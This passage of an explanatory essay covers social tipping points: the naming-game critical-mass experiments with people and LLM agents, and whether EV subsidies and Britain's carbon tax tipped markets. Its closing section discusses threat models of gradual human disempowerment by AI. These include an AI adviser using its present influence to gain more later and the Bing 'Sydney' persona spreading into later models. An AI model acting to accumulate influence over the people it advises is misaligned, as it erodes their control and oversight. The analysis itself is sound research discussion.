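In the five groups with smaller minorities, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In all five groups with larger minorities, most of the ordinary players switched. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over 72% to 100% of them, and the minority of 31% won over everyone. In one trial, the minority that failed and the one that succeeded differed in size by a single person.

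This is good evidence that a critical mass can exist in a real group of people, since the two groups in each trial differed by design only in the number of confederates. It is weaker evidence for the exact threshold, which in these groups could lie anywhere between 21%, the largest minority that failed, and 25%, the smallest that succeeded. In a group of 20 to 30, one person more or less changes the minority's share by three to five percentage points.

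### Where the 25% comes from

Centola and colleagues had predicted a critical mass of about 25% from a simple model in which each player remembers the names that the last M partners used and types the most common one. From the players' behaviour, they estimated that M was about 12, and with that value the model correctly predicted about 80% of individual choices.

A short calculation shows how the threshold arises in a very large group. Let C be the share of committed players and y the share of ordinary players who currently use the new name. The chance that a random partner uses the new name is then

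p = C + (1 − C)·y

An ordinary player uses the new name if more than half of the 12 remembered partners did, and tosses a coin if the count is six to six. The group is at rest when the share of ordinary players who choose the new name under this rule equals y. With C at 20%, it rests at a y of about 1.6%, because a player seldom has enough committed partners among the 12 remembered. With C at 24%, y is about 7.5%. When C is slightly above 24%, the low resting state disappears and the new name takes over completely. The calculated critical mass is 24.2%, the same figure Centola and colleagues found in their simulations.

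The threshold depends heavily on how many past partners players remember. The same calculation gives 11% if they remember four and about 39% if they remember a hundred, because a long memory of the old name outweighs a run of meetings with dissenters. Population size had little effect in the simulations. The threshold stayed at 24.2% for populations from 1,000 to 100,000, and in smaller ones chance only made it less sharp. Short trials can also make the threshold hard to see. Simulated minorities of 25% to 30% had not always prevailed after 45 rounds, the average length of the real trials.

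The calculation can also include how much people value the old convention, by assuming that players earn more for matching on the old name than on the new one and that they choose the name with the higher expected pay.

| What the old name pays compared with the new | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 10% |
| The same | 24% |
| Slightly more (by less than 40%) | 29% |
| Twice as much | 43% |
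| Three times as much | 53% |

Centola and colleagues ran simulations of this kind and concluded that a bias towards the old convention makes the critical mass only marginally larger. By this calculation, that is true of a slight bias, but a strong one nearly doubles the critical mass, and no minority is large enough if the old convention pays three times as much as the new one.

### The 25% rule

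Press coverage presented the result as a law of social change. One headline read "Tipping point for large-scale social change? Just 25 percent", and the environmental columnist George Monbiot used the figure to argue that climate campaigners should aim for a threshold of about a quarter of the population. Özden (2024), in *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, calls the experiment neat but argues that it provides extremely little evidence about issues people care about.

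His most important objection is that nobody cares what a stranger in a photograph is called, whereas eating meat or owning a car is part of how people live, and they won't give it up just because some people they meet have. Even for a choice as minor as using a reusable cup, he cites research that puts the tipping point at 50% to 65%. The table above supports him. An attachment worth twice the alternative requires a minority of 43%, even if people weigh the old and the new dispassionately.

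Özden also objects that the players received money for coordinating, and I think this is a weaker point only in part. 

Players earned the ten cents for any match, whatever the name, so they also had a financial reason to keep using the old name while most partners used it. Many real conventions, such as languages and file formats, reward coordination in much the same way. The objection is stronger for changes that cost money. Electric cars are often more expensive than petrol cars, a disadvantage that the new name in the naming game didn't have.

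His last objection is that people rarely learn norms in a series of one-to-one meetings with strangers. They talk in groups, read newspapers and scroll through social media. This need not raise the threshold. *Simplicial models of social contagion* showed that group encounters can change how a practice spreads. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) reports a simulation on recorded contacts in a French high school, in which one committed person among 327, or 0.3%, overturned the convention. The result is only simulated, and that run assumed that people don't always accept a group's consensus, but it suggests that how people meet can change the critical mass by a factor of almost a hundred.

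Another, less discussed difference is that the confederates used the new name in every encounter, whatever the consequences. People who agree with a cause in a survey exert much less pressure, even if they make up a quarter of the population.

Centola and colleagues gave most of these caveats themselves. They do not expect 25% to be a universal value, and they wrote that emotional and psychological commitment can add resistance in the real world and that changing their model's settings changes the threshold. They also noted that their result disagrees with models that predict 10% and is closer to the roughly 30% suggested by observational studies of women in corporate leadership. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review, lists estimates from 3.5% to 40%. The existence of a threshold is therefore much better supported than any particular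 number.

### When people have a stake in the old norm

James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied a harder case in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021). Their participants' preferences shifted gradually until the established choice was bad for the group, but anyone who abandoned it early was still penalized for differing from the others. Many groups kept the old norm, although their members would have been better off switching together. Most groups switched when participants were helped to reach a common understanding of the benefits of change.

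Granovetter's logic explains why groups get stuck. Each person's threshold depends on what they would gain from the change and on the penalty for standing out, so a norm can long outlive its usefulness if the penalty is high. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes the main result as showing that one can predict where a tipping point lies from measurable features of the population. That is more useful for policy than a fixed percentage, because a government could in principle measure those features. However, the researchers knew the preferences and penalties exactly in the laboratory, even when participants chose the penalty themselves (and set it too high), whereas outside it someone would have to estimate both.

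People can also be wrong about what others believe. A reader who replied to Özden cited research by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn in Saudi Arabia. Telling men what other men really thought about women working outside the home raised the share who accepted help finding work for their wives by nine percentage points, or 36%. Correcting a mistaken belief can therefore change behaviour, but this increase alone doesn't establish a tipping point, because it doesn't show whether those men's decisions went on to persuade others.

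It also matters whom a campaign persuades. Campaigns often work with people who are already inclined to give up a harmful tradition. In *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (2020), Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and Ernst Fehr use models motivated by female genital cutting. They argue that a representative sample of the population is a more reliable target for spreading the change.

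A variant of Granovetter's crowd, again with invented numbers, shows why. Take 100 people whose thresholds are spread evenly from 20 to 80, so nobody changes first. A campaign then persuades 30 of them to change regardless of what the others do. If it picks the 30 most willing people, whose thresholds run from 20 to about 38, everyone else needs to see at least 38 others change. Only 30 have, so the change stops there. If it instead picks 30 people spread evenly across the range, about a dozen of the rest have thresholds of 30 or less. They join, which brings in others, until all 100 have changed.

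With these thresholds, a campaign aimed at a representative mix of people needs to persuade just over 20, while one aimed at the most willing needs to persuade 50. But reluctant people are harder to persuade, and the representative campaign loses its advantage if the average person takes more than two and a half times as much effort as a willing one.

Efferson, Vogt and Fehr also warn that ordinary differences between people can severely limit how far a change spreads by itself, and that when a tradition is tied to group identity, a campaign may first need to break that tie. Sönke Ehret and colleagues also warn about group identity in the title of their 2022 paper on an experiment, *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*.

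### Populations of AI agents

Researchers can now run the naming game with large language models in place of people, which makes it easy to repeat and vary. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used groups of 24 to 48 agents, all copies of the same model. The agents chose between two letters, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and remembered their last three to five rounds. Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always played the other.

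The critical mass ranged from 2% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67%, a majority, with Llama-2-70b-Chat. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the agents abandoned one of the two letters even when none of them were committed.

The reason is a bias that appears only when agents interact. Agents of that model had no significant preference between the letters Q and M in their first round. By the third, they responded differently to histories that were identical except for swapped letters. After one sequence of two failed rounds they chose M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped they chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this add up as agents meet, so a group drifts towards one "strong" convention. It takes many dissenters to overturn that convention, but only a few to overturn the weak one.

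Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found an extreme case with a DeepSeek model. A committed minority of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For another pair of words, the figures were 21% and 29%. At least in these populations, critical mass therefore depends on which two conventions are competing and on the direction of the change.

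Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated groups of 10,000 agents. They drew each agent's choices from records of how four models respond to every possible memory, which Flint and others had compiled for an earlier study. When any agent could meet any other, the median critical masses over eleven word pairs were as follows.

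| Model | To overturn the strong convention | To overturn the weak one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 26% |

The critical mass also depends on where the committed agents sit in a network. Passaro and colleagues placed them on a network in which a few agents have many contacts and most have few. The median critical mass across all the models was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least connected positions. With random placement, networks were easier to tip than fully mixed populations for most of the models, but Llama's strong convention was harder to overturn on a network.

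The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The results are also weak evidence about people. Ashery and colleagues write that they do not treat the agents as stand-ins for human participants, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* cites warnings that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations. The experiments are more useful as a check on the theory. In a game almost identical to the one that gave 25% with people, the threshold ranged from zero to a majority depending on which models were playing and what they were choosing between.

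### What counts as a social tipping point?

The naming game has a precise critical mass because its designers know all the rules. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to decide what counts as a tipping point. Manjana Milkoreit and colleagues (2018) reviewed five decades of work across several fields. According to *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence*, by Perera, Abaeiani and colleagues (2026), Milkoreit's team found 23 features in existing definitions and reduced them to a working definition based on non-linear change, reinforcing feedback and limited reversibility. Ricarda Winkelmann and colleagues (2022) then set out tests for distinguishing social tipping from physical tipping, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Others have added intent and desirability as features specific to social tipping.

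Centola's groups clearly meet the first two conditions of Milkoreit's definition. Each convert made the next conversion more likely, and a slightly larger minority produced a very different outcome. We don't know whether the groups meet the third, because the confederates kept typing the new name until the game ended, and it might not have lasted without them. In the model it would have, since nobody has a reason to go back once everyone remembers only the new name.

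Adding desirability is questionable because the classification then depends on who is judging, and a change that some people welcome may leave others worse off. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, criticise work on "positive tipping points", such as the spread of electric vehicles, for often leaving out who gains and who loses.

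Critics who call the term overused point first to how quickly it spread. Özden cites a review finding that 47% of all papers mentioning social tipping points appeared in 2020 and 2021. He worries that the idea gives campaigners false comfort, because a stalled movement looks just like one that is about to tip. A later review by Milkoreit found that most of the research is still conceptual, because testing the ideas empirically is expensive. Whether a change counts as a tipping point can also depend on the period studied, since a change that looks abrupt over a century may look gradual over a decade. Even careful authors overstate the evidence. Perera and colleagues, for example, attribute the finding of a one-quarter threshold to "field experiments", although Centola's groups played an online game for ten cents a round.

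Defenders of the concept have mostly replied by tightening it. Jennifer Hodbod and colleagues drew up rules for case studies that require evidence of the feedback mechanism as well as of fast change. Timothy Lenton and colleagues proposed tests to distinguish tipping points that people can act on from thresholds that a system happens to cross. Özden's critic also argued that some social systems have thresholds built in. A law passes or fails on a set number of votes, so a small shift in opinion can produce a large change in the rules, and people then learn something from the new law about what others think. The vote threshold alone involves no feedback, so it would not count as tipping under Milkoreit's definition. What people learn from the law supplies the feedback, but someone would still have to show that it is strong enough.

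Rocha and colleagues reserve "tipping point" for a critical value and use "threshold" for the boundary that a critical mass marks. They also suggest thinking of lines or surfaces instead of points, because several conditions usually matter at once. The naming game's payoff table is a simple example of such a line. A committed minority of 30% fails when the old name pays twice as much as the new one and succeeds when the two pay the same, so anyone who can change the payoffs can change how large a minority needs to be to succeed.

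## Have taxes and subsidies tipped real markets?

In the calculations on the naming game, a committed minority needed fewer members when the old name had a lower payoff. Governments change payoffs in real markets with taxes and subsidies, and some researchers believe that a few of these changes have tipped industries. Noema's *How Positive Climate Tipping Points Could Save Our Planet*, an article about work by the climate scientist Tim Lenton and others, credits "relatively modest policies" with setting off the spread of electric cars and the end of coal power in some countries.

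Three questions help to test a claim that a tax or subsidy tipped a market. Was the change in the tax or subsidy small compared with the response? Which reinforcing loop took over? Did the new state last after the tax or subsidy ended? The third test is the hardest to pass, because any large enough subsidy will change what people buy, but the change will outlast the subsidy only if the market has tipped.

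### What a subsidy leaves behind

*Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization* (2014) includes the simplest case, in which nobody's decision to adopt a service affects anyone else's. A subsidy raises adoption while it lasts. Once it ends, adoption falls back toward the only level it can sustain without a subsidy, which is half the population in the paper's example. The length of the subsidy doesn't change where adoption ends up.

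Car buyers affect one another. *Transition Challenges for Alternative Fuel Vehicle and Transportation Systems* (Struben and Sterman, 2008) uses system dynamics to model how cars with new kinds of engine compete with petrol cars. Several reinforcing loops could help the new cars, because higher sales bring economies of scale, more research, production experience and more filling stations, each of which makes the next car easier to sell.

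Struben and Sterman concentrate on a feedback loop that operates before buyers compare prices. People choose only among cars they would seriously consider, and they come to consider a new kind by seeing advertising, driving one or hearing about it from others. This familiarity fades unless it is renewed. Struben and Sterman found a critical threshold below which a new technology cannot sustain itself, and concluded that marketing and subsidies must stay in place for a long time to get past it. Word of mouth from people who don't own the new car also matters, because at first almost nobody owns one.

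A sketch with one stock and invented numbers, much simpler than their model, shows why stopping early can waste the money. Let x be the electric share of the cars on the road, and suppose that cars last 15 years:

dx/dt = (s − x)/15, where s = a·x²/(x² + 0.04)

Here s is the electric share of new sales. The fraction x²/(x² + 0.04) is the share of buyers who would consider an electric car, which reaches one half when 20% of cars on the road are electric. The parameter a is the share of those people who then buy one. If a is 0.5 without a subsidy, the electric share can settle at zero or at 40%, and the critical mass between them is 10%. If a subsidy raises a to 0.8, the critical mass falls to about 5%. If the government starts the subsidy when 7% of cars are electric, the result depends on when the subsidy stops.

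| Subsidy ends after | Electric share of cars on the road | Share of sales just before | Share of sales just after | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.8% | 13.1% | 8.2% | Electric cars slowly disappear |
| 15 years | 10.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% | Share climbs towards 40% |

Electric car sales drop by three-eighths in both cases on the day the subsidy ends, so a slump then doesn't show that the policy failed. A better test is whether the electric share of new sales still exceeds the electric share of cars on the road. After ten years of subsidy, the share of new sales falls just short. Electric cars had reached 13% of sales by then, but the critical mass of 10% applies to cars on the road, where the electric share lags behind its share of sales. The two outcomes would also be hard to tell apart for years, because the share on the road at first rises or falls by less than a tenth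 of a percentage point a year.

If the product were so unattractive that a was below 0.4 without the subsidy, the high resting state would not exist, and the electric share would shrink whenever the subsidy stopped, however long it had lasted. Real products improve, though, so a subsidy can also work by keeping one on sale until a has risen. Programmes that give assets to very poor households are designed in the similar hope that one large transfer will get people past a threshold when smaller ones would not.

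### Norway's long exemption

Norway is the usual example of a car market that tipped. The government exempted electric cars from its purchase tax in the 1990s and from its 25% value added tax in 2001. Electric cars were about 3% of new sales in 2012, more than half in 2020 and about 96% in 2025. The Positive News article *Four positive tipping points that could trigger unstoppable change* reports Lenton's estimate that Norway is about nine years ahead of the global car market.

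The exemptions took a quarter or more off the price that buyers would otherwise have paid, and drivers also got cheaper tolls and access to bus lanes. These incentives had little effect for a decade, while few good electric cars were on sale. Sales surged later, when better models arrived and the price gap was already in place. This resembles Lamberson and Page's contextual tip, though here the cars changed gradually while the tax rate stayed the same.

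Whether electric cars would keep their market share without government help remains partly open. Since 2023, buyers have paid value added tax on the part of an electric car's price above 500,000 kroner, and the electric share has continued to rise. That is encouraging, but petrol cars still carry heavy purchase taxes, so the government has removed only part of electric cars' tax advantage.

Norway's success also set off a balancing loop, because local privileges for electric cars become harder to defend as more people use them. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (Dunker and Garg, 2026) cites research finding that these privileges raised sales and cut emissions but later mainly benefited richer households. The growing number of electric cars then clogged the bus lanes. An earlier study of Oslo counted lost toll revenue among the costs.

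### Three withdrawals

New Zealand provides the cleanest test so far, because a new government ended its Clean Car Discount outright in December 2023. The scheme had paid buyers of new electric cars up to NZ$8,625 since July 2021, and had charged a fee on cars with high emissions since April 2022. Dunker and Garg compared New Zealand's electric car registrations with those in Queensland, an Australian state with a similar car market.

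When New Zealand introduced its rebates, registrations there roughly tripled, but they also tripled in Queensland, which had no rebate yet. In the main estimate, the subsidy had no measurable effect. Another estimate, which accounts for Queensland already catching up before the rebates, finds a gradual gain for New Zealand. Dunker and Garg call that evidence suggestive.

The repeal had a much clearer effect. Registrations fell by about 72% relative to Queensland, with a margin of error from about 51% to 84%. A market that had tipped should show the opposite pattern, a large response to the subsidy and a small one to its removal.

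Part of the drop came from buyers rushing to buy before the rebate ended. The 72% figure overstates the lasting loss because it is measured against August to December 2023, which includes that rush. Even so, registrations in 2025 averaged about 1,490 a month, a third more than in 2024 but still less than half the 2023 average. From April 2024, owners of electric cars also had to pay road charges of NZ$76 per 1,000 km, or roughly NZ$900 a year for someone who drives 12,000 km. The data cannot separate the effect of these charges from the effect of losing the rebate.

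But the market did not collapse. In 2024, monthly registrations of battery cars rose by roughly 580 over the year, the same pace as before the repeal, though from a much lower starting point. This looks like a market with one stable level of sales, which rises as the technology improves and moves up or down with the subsidy. It does not rule out a tipping point that New Zealand had yet to reach.

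Germany and the United States ended larger programmes. Germany stopped its purchase bonus, worth up to €4,500 from the state, with only days of notice in December 2023. The US federal tax credit of up to $7,500 ended on 30 September 2025. German registration statistics and American industry estimates give roughly these shares of new sales for battery cars:

| | Before | Final rush | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
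| Germany | 18% (2023) | 23% (December 2023) | 10% (January 2024) |
| United States | 7.5% (first half of 2025) | 10.5% (third quarter) | 6% (fourth quarter) |

In Germany the share was about 14% for 2024 as a whole and returned to about 19% in 2025, without the bonus. Electric cars were then only about 3% of the cars on German roads, so their numbers kept growing even in 2024. In the sketch above, that would mean the market had passed its critical mass.

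Germany's electric car market recovered after the purchase bonus ended, but other policies were supporting it. The European Union tightened its limits on carmakers' average emissions in 2025, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to discount electric cars, and company cars kept generous tax breaks. Germany then introduced a new bonus for households on low and middle incomes in 2026, so later sales figures don't show how the market does without one. The recovery is therefore decent evidence that the market can survive the end of a purchase bonus, but weak evidence that it can survive without any policy support.

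Purchases brought forward could account for the whole American slump, because the average share over the second half of 2025 was about 8%, slightly higher than in the first half. A single quarter so close to a deadline isn't enough to tell where a market will settle.

### A loop that crosses borders

National comparisons miss a feedback loop that crosses borders. Carmakers and battery makers learn from everything they produce, wherever they sell it, so a subsidy in one country makes electric cars cheaper in others. Geels and Ayoub (2023), in *A socio-technical transition perspective on positive tipping points in climate change mitigation*, report that the price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by 89% between 2010 and 2020. If the price drops by 20% with each doubling of total production, a common rule of thumb, that fall takes about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in total production,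 which no country of five million people could have caused by itself.

Batteries stayed cheaper after Germany ended its bonus, partly because of purchases by German buyers and many more in China. Sales may therefore recover after a subsidy ends because of changes in the world market, such as cheaper batteries. That can happen in a country that never had a subsidy, as the tripling in Queensland suggests.

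China is large enough for its own battery production to drive the learning loop, in which costs fall as production grows. It introduced national purchase subsidies for electric vehicles in 2010. Combined with provincial subsidies, they reached $18,500 per car in 2013, and officials then reduced them in steps as costs fell. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) simulates the market without the national subsidy and finds that adoption would have been delayed by about three years. When the model lets battery costs depend on past production, its estimate of 2024 sales without the subsidy drops to 2.8 million, so the learning loop made the subsidy more effective.

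China ended the national purchase subsidy at the end of 2022 and sales kept growing, although buyers still paid no purchase tax. Among the car markets, this is the best evidence that a subsidy can become unnecessary. But the estimated delay of three years without the subsidy suggests that it sped up a change that was coming anyway, rather than determining which of two lasting states the market reached. That is still a large benefit. The estimate also depends on a model in which buyers ignore future prices and manufacturers ignore the effect of their output on later battery costs. Manufacturers who planned ahead might have cut prices early to gain experience, and the subsidy would then have mattered less.

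The same learning helps other industries. Global Tipping Points' *Fast growth in renewable electricity supply drives social tipping* (2023) describes falling costs and improving performance as the main loop behind wind and solar power, and notes that electric cars also lower the cost of the batteries that store renewable electricity. Imitation is another loop. Krueger and colleagues cite data from California, where one more household solar installation raised the probability of another by almost a percentage point, and from Germany, where a similar pattern fades with distance.

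### Seven loops, two sequences

Geels and Ayoub think that research on tipping points gives too little attention to companies, politicians and public debate. They describe seven feedback loops that connect technology with firms, users, policymakers and the public. Two familiar ones are that adoption lowers costs and that rising sales persuade firms to invest. In the political loops, a growing industry can lobby for better support, officials adjust policies they see working or failing, and favourable press coverage makes the technology and its subsidies easier to defend.

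Electric cars show that firms' expectations can change before a technology spreads. In 2008 and 2009 most big carmakers dismissed the technology. Honda called battery cars impractical, and Toyota foresaw only a limited market. Between 2015 and 2017 many of them committed to it. Geels and Ayoub attribute this to cheaper batteries, fast growth in China, where annual sales nearly tripled in 2015, and stricter policies. Volkswagen also needed a new direction after regulators caught it cheating on diesel emissions tests, and its change of strategy pushed its rivals to follow. The number of electric cars on the road took off later, around 2019 in Britain and 2020 worldwide.

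Energy companies built offshore wind farms in Britain before they made the technology central to their strategy. Until 2009, a support scheme treated all renewable technologies alike, and offshore wind was too expensive to gain much from it. The government then doubled support for offshore wind, giving developers an estimated premium of £100 per megawatt-hour for 20 years. Offshore wind supplied 0.4% of Britain's electricity in 2009 and 11% in 2021. Energy companies still worried in their annual reports about depending on subsidies, and they made offshore wind central to their strategy only in 2015 to 2017.

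Meanwhile the government had changed the form of support. In 2013 it introduced contracts that guaranteed a fixed price for 15 years, and from the first auction in 2014–15 developers competed for them. Developers receive the difference when the market price is below the guaranteed price, and pay it back when the market price is above. The guaranteed price in these auctions fell by 68% between 2015 and 2022, partly because of larger turbines and specialised ships, and partly because lenders charged less as they gained experience. The cost of capital fell from 10% in 2010 to below 7% in 2020. For a wind farm that repays its building costs over 25 years, a fall from 10% to 7% cuts the yearly payments by about 22%, even if building costs stay the same.

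The study is good evidence of which loops were at work and in what order, but much weaker evidence that either market had a second resting state. Geels and Ayoub chose two technologies that had already taken off, so their cases cannot show how often the same loops fail to start. Krueger and colleagues mention one failure in the Netherlands, where offshore wind stagnated despite a similar starting point. They cite research that attributes this to Dutch attempts to fit the technology into existing rules.

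Geels and Ayoub also place the tipping point where growth speeds up markedly. But growth can speed up and then slow while every parameter and resting state stays the same, as in the one-contact cycling model. Geels and Ayoub prefer to speak of tipping dynamics that last several years, which fits their evidence better than a single critical number.

By 2023, inflation and higher interest rates had raised the cost of offshore wind in Britain. The government nevertheless set the maximum price in that year's auction at £44 per megawatt-hour in 2012 money, and no offshore wind developer bid. Bidders returned at the next auction, when the government raised the maximum to £73. The earlier support had a lasting effect, because the industry kept its turbines, ships and skills, but new projects still depended on the government setting a high enough maximum price.

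### Coal loses its place in the queue

Britain's coal industry did not come back. The tax's contribution depended on how the electricity market decides which power stations run. Those with the lowest running costs generally go first, and more expensive ones start up only when demand requires them. A station that costs slightly more to run than its competitors may therefore stand idle for most of the year.

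As a rounded illustration, suppose that coal costs £22 per megawatt-hour of electricity and gas costs £33, and that coal emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and gas emits 0.4. With a carbon price of £20 a tonne, coal costs £40 to run and gas £41, so coal stations run first. At £24 a tonne, coal costs £43.60 and gas £42.60, so gas stations run first. A £4 rise in the carbon price can therefore move a large part of the country's generation from coal to gas.

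This is a threshold, but it need not be a tipping point, because there is no reinforcing loop. Running one more gas-fired power station does not make the next one cheaper to run. If anything, the extra demand raises the price of gas, which is a balancing loop. If the carbon price fell back to £20, coal would run ahead of gas again, and the switch back would happen at the same carbon price as the original switch. Even a very large response can therefore leave no hysteresis. In practice the switch is also less sudden, since stations differ in efficiency and change places one by one.

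Britain introduced its carbon price support in April 2013. Generators pay it on top of the price of European emissions permits (British ones since 2021). The table gives approximate figures from government statistics.

| Year | Carbon price support from April (£ per tonne) | Coal's share of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | none | 39% |
| 2013 | 5 | 36% |
| 2014 | 10 | 30% |
| 2015 | 18 | 22% |
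| 2016 | 18 | 9% |
| 2017 | 18 | 7% |
| 2018 | 18 | 5% |
| 2019 | 18 | 2% |

The timing fits the idea that the tax moved gas ahead of coal in the queue to supply power. Coal's share fell most between 2015 and 2016, after the tax rate had nearly doubled. Permits cost only a few pounds at the time, so the £18 tax made the total carbon price several times higher in Britain than on the Continent. That was a large change for generators, even though £18 looks small next to the end of an industry.

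Other changes also helped reduce coal's share. The price of gas fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, which, like the tax, favoured gas over coal. European air pollution rules had already forced several old coal stations to close by the end of 2015. Wind and solar power were growing, demand for electricity was falling, and the owners of Britain's largest coal station, Drax, were converting it to burn wood. In November 2015 the government said it intended to end coal power by 2025. We therefore can't tell from the yearly shares alone how much of the fall the tax caused.

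Closures made the change hard to undo. A coal station that runs for only a few hundred hours a year still needs staff, maintenance and a grid connection. Once its earnings no longer covered these costs, the owner shut it and often demolished it. The government's deadline also discouraged spending on repairs. When gas became extremely expensive in 2021 and 2022, coal would have been the cheaper fuel for long periods, but its share stayed at around 2% because few stations remained. The last one closed in September 2024.

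Coal's decline would therefore survive the removal of the tax, but for a reason that has little to do with feedback. Switching a station off costs almost nothing, while rebuilding one takes years and billions of pounds. A temporary tax can have a permanent effect in any market where leaving is cheap and returning is expensive, even if that market never had two stable states. The tax's duration also matters, because if the government had abolished it after six months, most of the stations would still have been there and could have returned to their old role.

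### Taxes that work in proportion

Many taxes change behaviour a little when they rise a little. Cigarette taxes are the best-studied example. Economists usually estimate that in rich countries, a 10% increase in the price of cigarettes reduces consumption by about 4%. Governments have raised tobacco taxes many times from very different starting levels, and smoking has usually declined roughly in line with the price increase.

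Krueger and colleagues include the shift from smoking to non-smoking as the norm among their examples of social change. That shift took decades, and besides raising taxes, governments banned advertising, restricted smoking indoors and publicised the health risks. Peer influence probably made each tax rise somewhat more effective. A reinforcing loop has this effect when its gain is too low to make the change self-sustaining, and the response stays in proportion to the tax.

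New Zealand's fee on high-emission cars, which could reach NZ$4,500 for a new vehicle, seems to have done even less. Buyers rushed to register pick-ups in March 2022, the month before the fee started, and registrations then dropped and settled. Dunker and Garg conclude that the fee had no lasting effect on these vehicles, perhaps because it was small compared with their price. Sales of petrol and diesel cars did not jump when the fee ended. The simpler explanation is that hybrids were taking over part of the market at the same time, though it could also be hysteresis, if buyers had given up petrol and diesel cars for good.

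Overall, the New Zealand scheme worked while it lasted. The average new registration emitted 93 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in the scheme's final month, when a last-minute rush for electric cars lowered the average, and 168 grams a month later. By the end of 2024 the average was 151 grams, well above the 132 grams of April 2022, when the fees began. Effects of this kind last only as long as the policy does, so a government that relies on them has to keep paying or charging. But it can adjust the rate as it learns how people respond, and it doesn't need to know where a critical value lies, which researchers have tried to find from early signals such as those in the used-car market.

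## Which feedback loops could take influence away from people as AI spreads?

Researchers could trace the loops behind electric cars and British coal because those markets had already changed. Nobody has yet seen an economy that runs with little human work, so the case for loops by which AI might take influence away from people rests mostly on argument, supported by a few measurements of jobs and skills. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people, and that AI could remove that need.

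### What institutions need people for

Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer's coffee to earn money, and she can pay because she earns money too. The economy can provide for her even if nobody in it cares about her. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of pressure on the economy to serve people implicit, and distinguish it from explicit pressure such as votes, strikes and boycotts. If AI did most of the work, the implicit pressure would weaken without anyone deciding to abolish it. Much of the explicit pressure would disappear too, because a strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with machines.

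Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives people leverage. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and states funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens than states funded by taxing them. A cultural movement that ruins its followers is limited because it eventually runs out of them, but AI systems could keep spreading its ideas after people had stopped.

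This could all happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but make a smaller share of decisions. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues describe the feedback loops and think the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible, but they give no critical value and list the tipping points among the questions still to research.

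### Loops that amplify the loss

A firm that lets AI choose suppliers or investments without a manager's approval may cut its costs and lower its prices. Its rivals then lose customers unless they do the same, and each firm that follows adds to the pressure on the rest. The gain of this loop depends on how much profit a firm that hasn't automated loses each time another rival does. If it loses nothing, firms may still adopt AI because it is cheap, but one firm's adoption doesn't push others to follow. Taxes affect the decision to automate, because employers pay social contributions on wages and nothing similar on software. Automation also reduces the wages that customers spend, which complicates its effect on profits.

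Expectations of automation can start another reinforcing loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training an apprentice costs a firm $30,000 and brings in $10,000 a year for five years, so the firm makes a profit on it. If managers expect AI to take over the job after two years, they expect only $20,000 back and stop training. A few years later the firm lacks skilled staff and buys the AI system, even if it is worse than the apprentice would have been. Kulveit and colleagues call the decision to stop training anticipatory disinvestment. The loop's gain depends on how far training falls when people expect automation, and on how much the resulting shortage speeds automation up.

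Companies can also spend the profits of automation on lobbying for rules that make automation more profitable. The gain of this loop is the share of extra profit spent on lobbying times the extra profit each lobbying dollar brings in. If firms spend 1% of new profits this way, each dollar spent on lobbying has to bring in $100 of extra profit for the loop to sustain itself. That return is hard to achieve, though a single favourable law can be worth a great deal to an industry. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public attitudes.

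A small but complete feedback loop has already occurred in culture, though it did little harm. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot met a moody, sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. They posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The gain of such a loop depends on how much of the material that people and models learn from was written by AI, and on how strongly the AI-written material shapes what they produce next.

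The same thing can happen between one person and one adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formal model of a person who follows an AI's advice with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The probability rises each time they rely on the advice and fades when they don't. If reliance grows faster with use than it fades, the adviser can use its present influence to gain more later. The model leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route.

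*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper, argues that the process starts with culture. In its account, distorted values lead to bad politics, then weak regulation, then faster adoption of AI, which distorts values further. The paper claims this is already visible in social media, but its source is a 2014 chapter about algorithms, which is too early to settle how social media affected elections over the following decade. The order is also doubtful, since competition between firms could drive adoption without any change in values.

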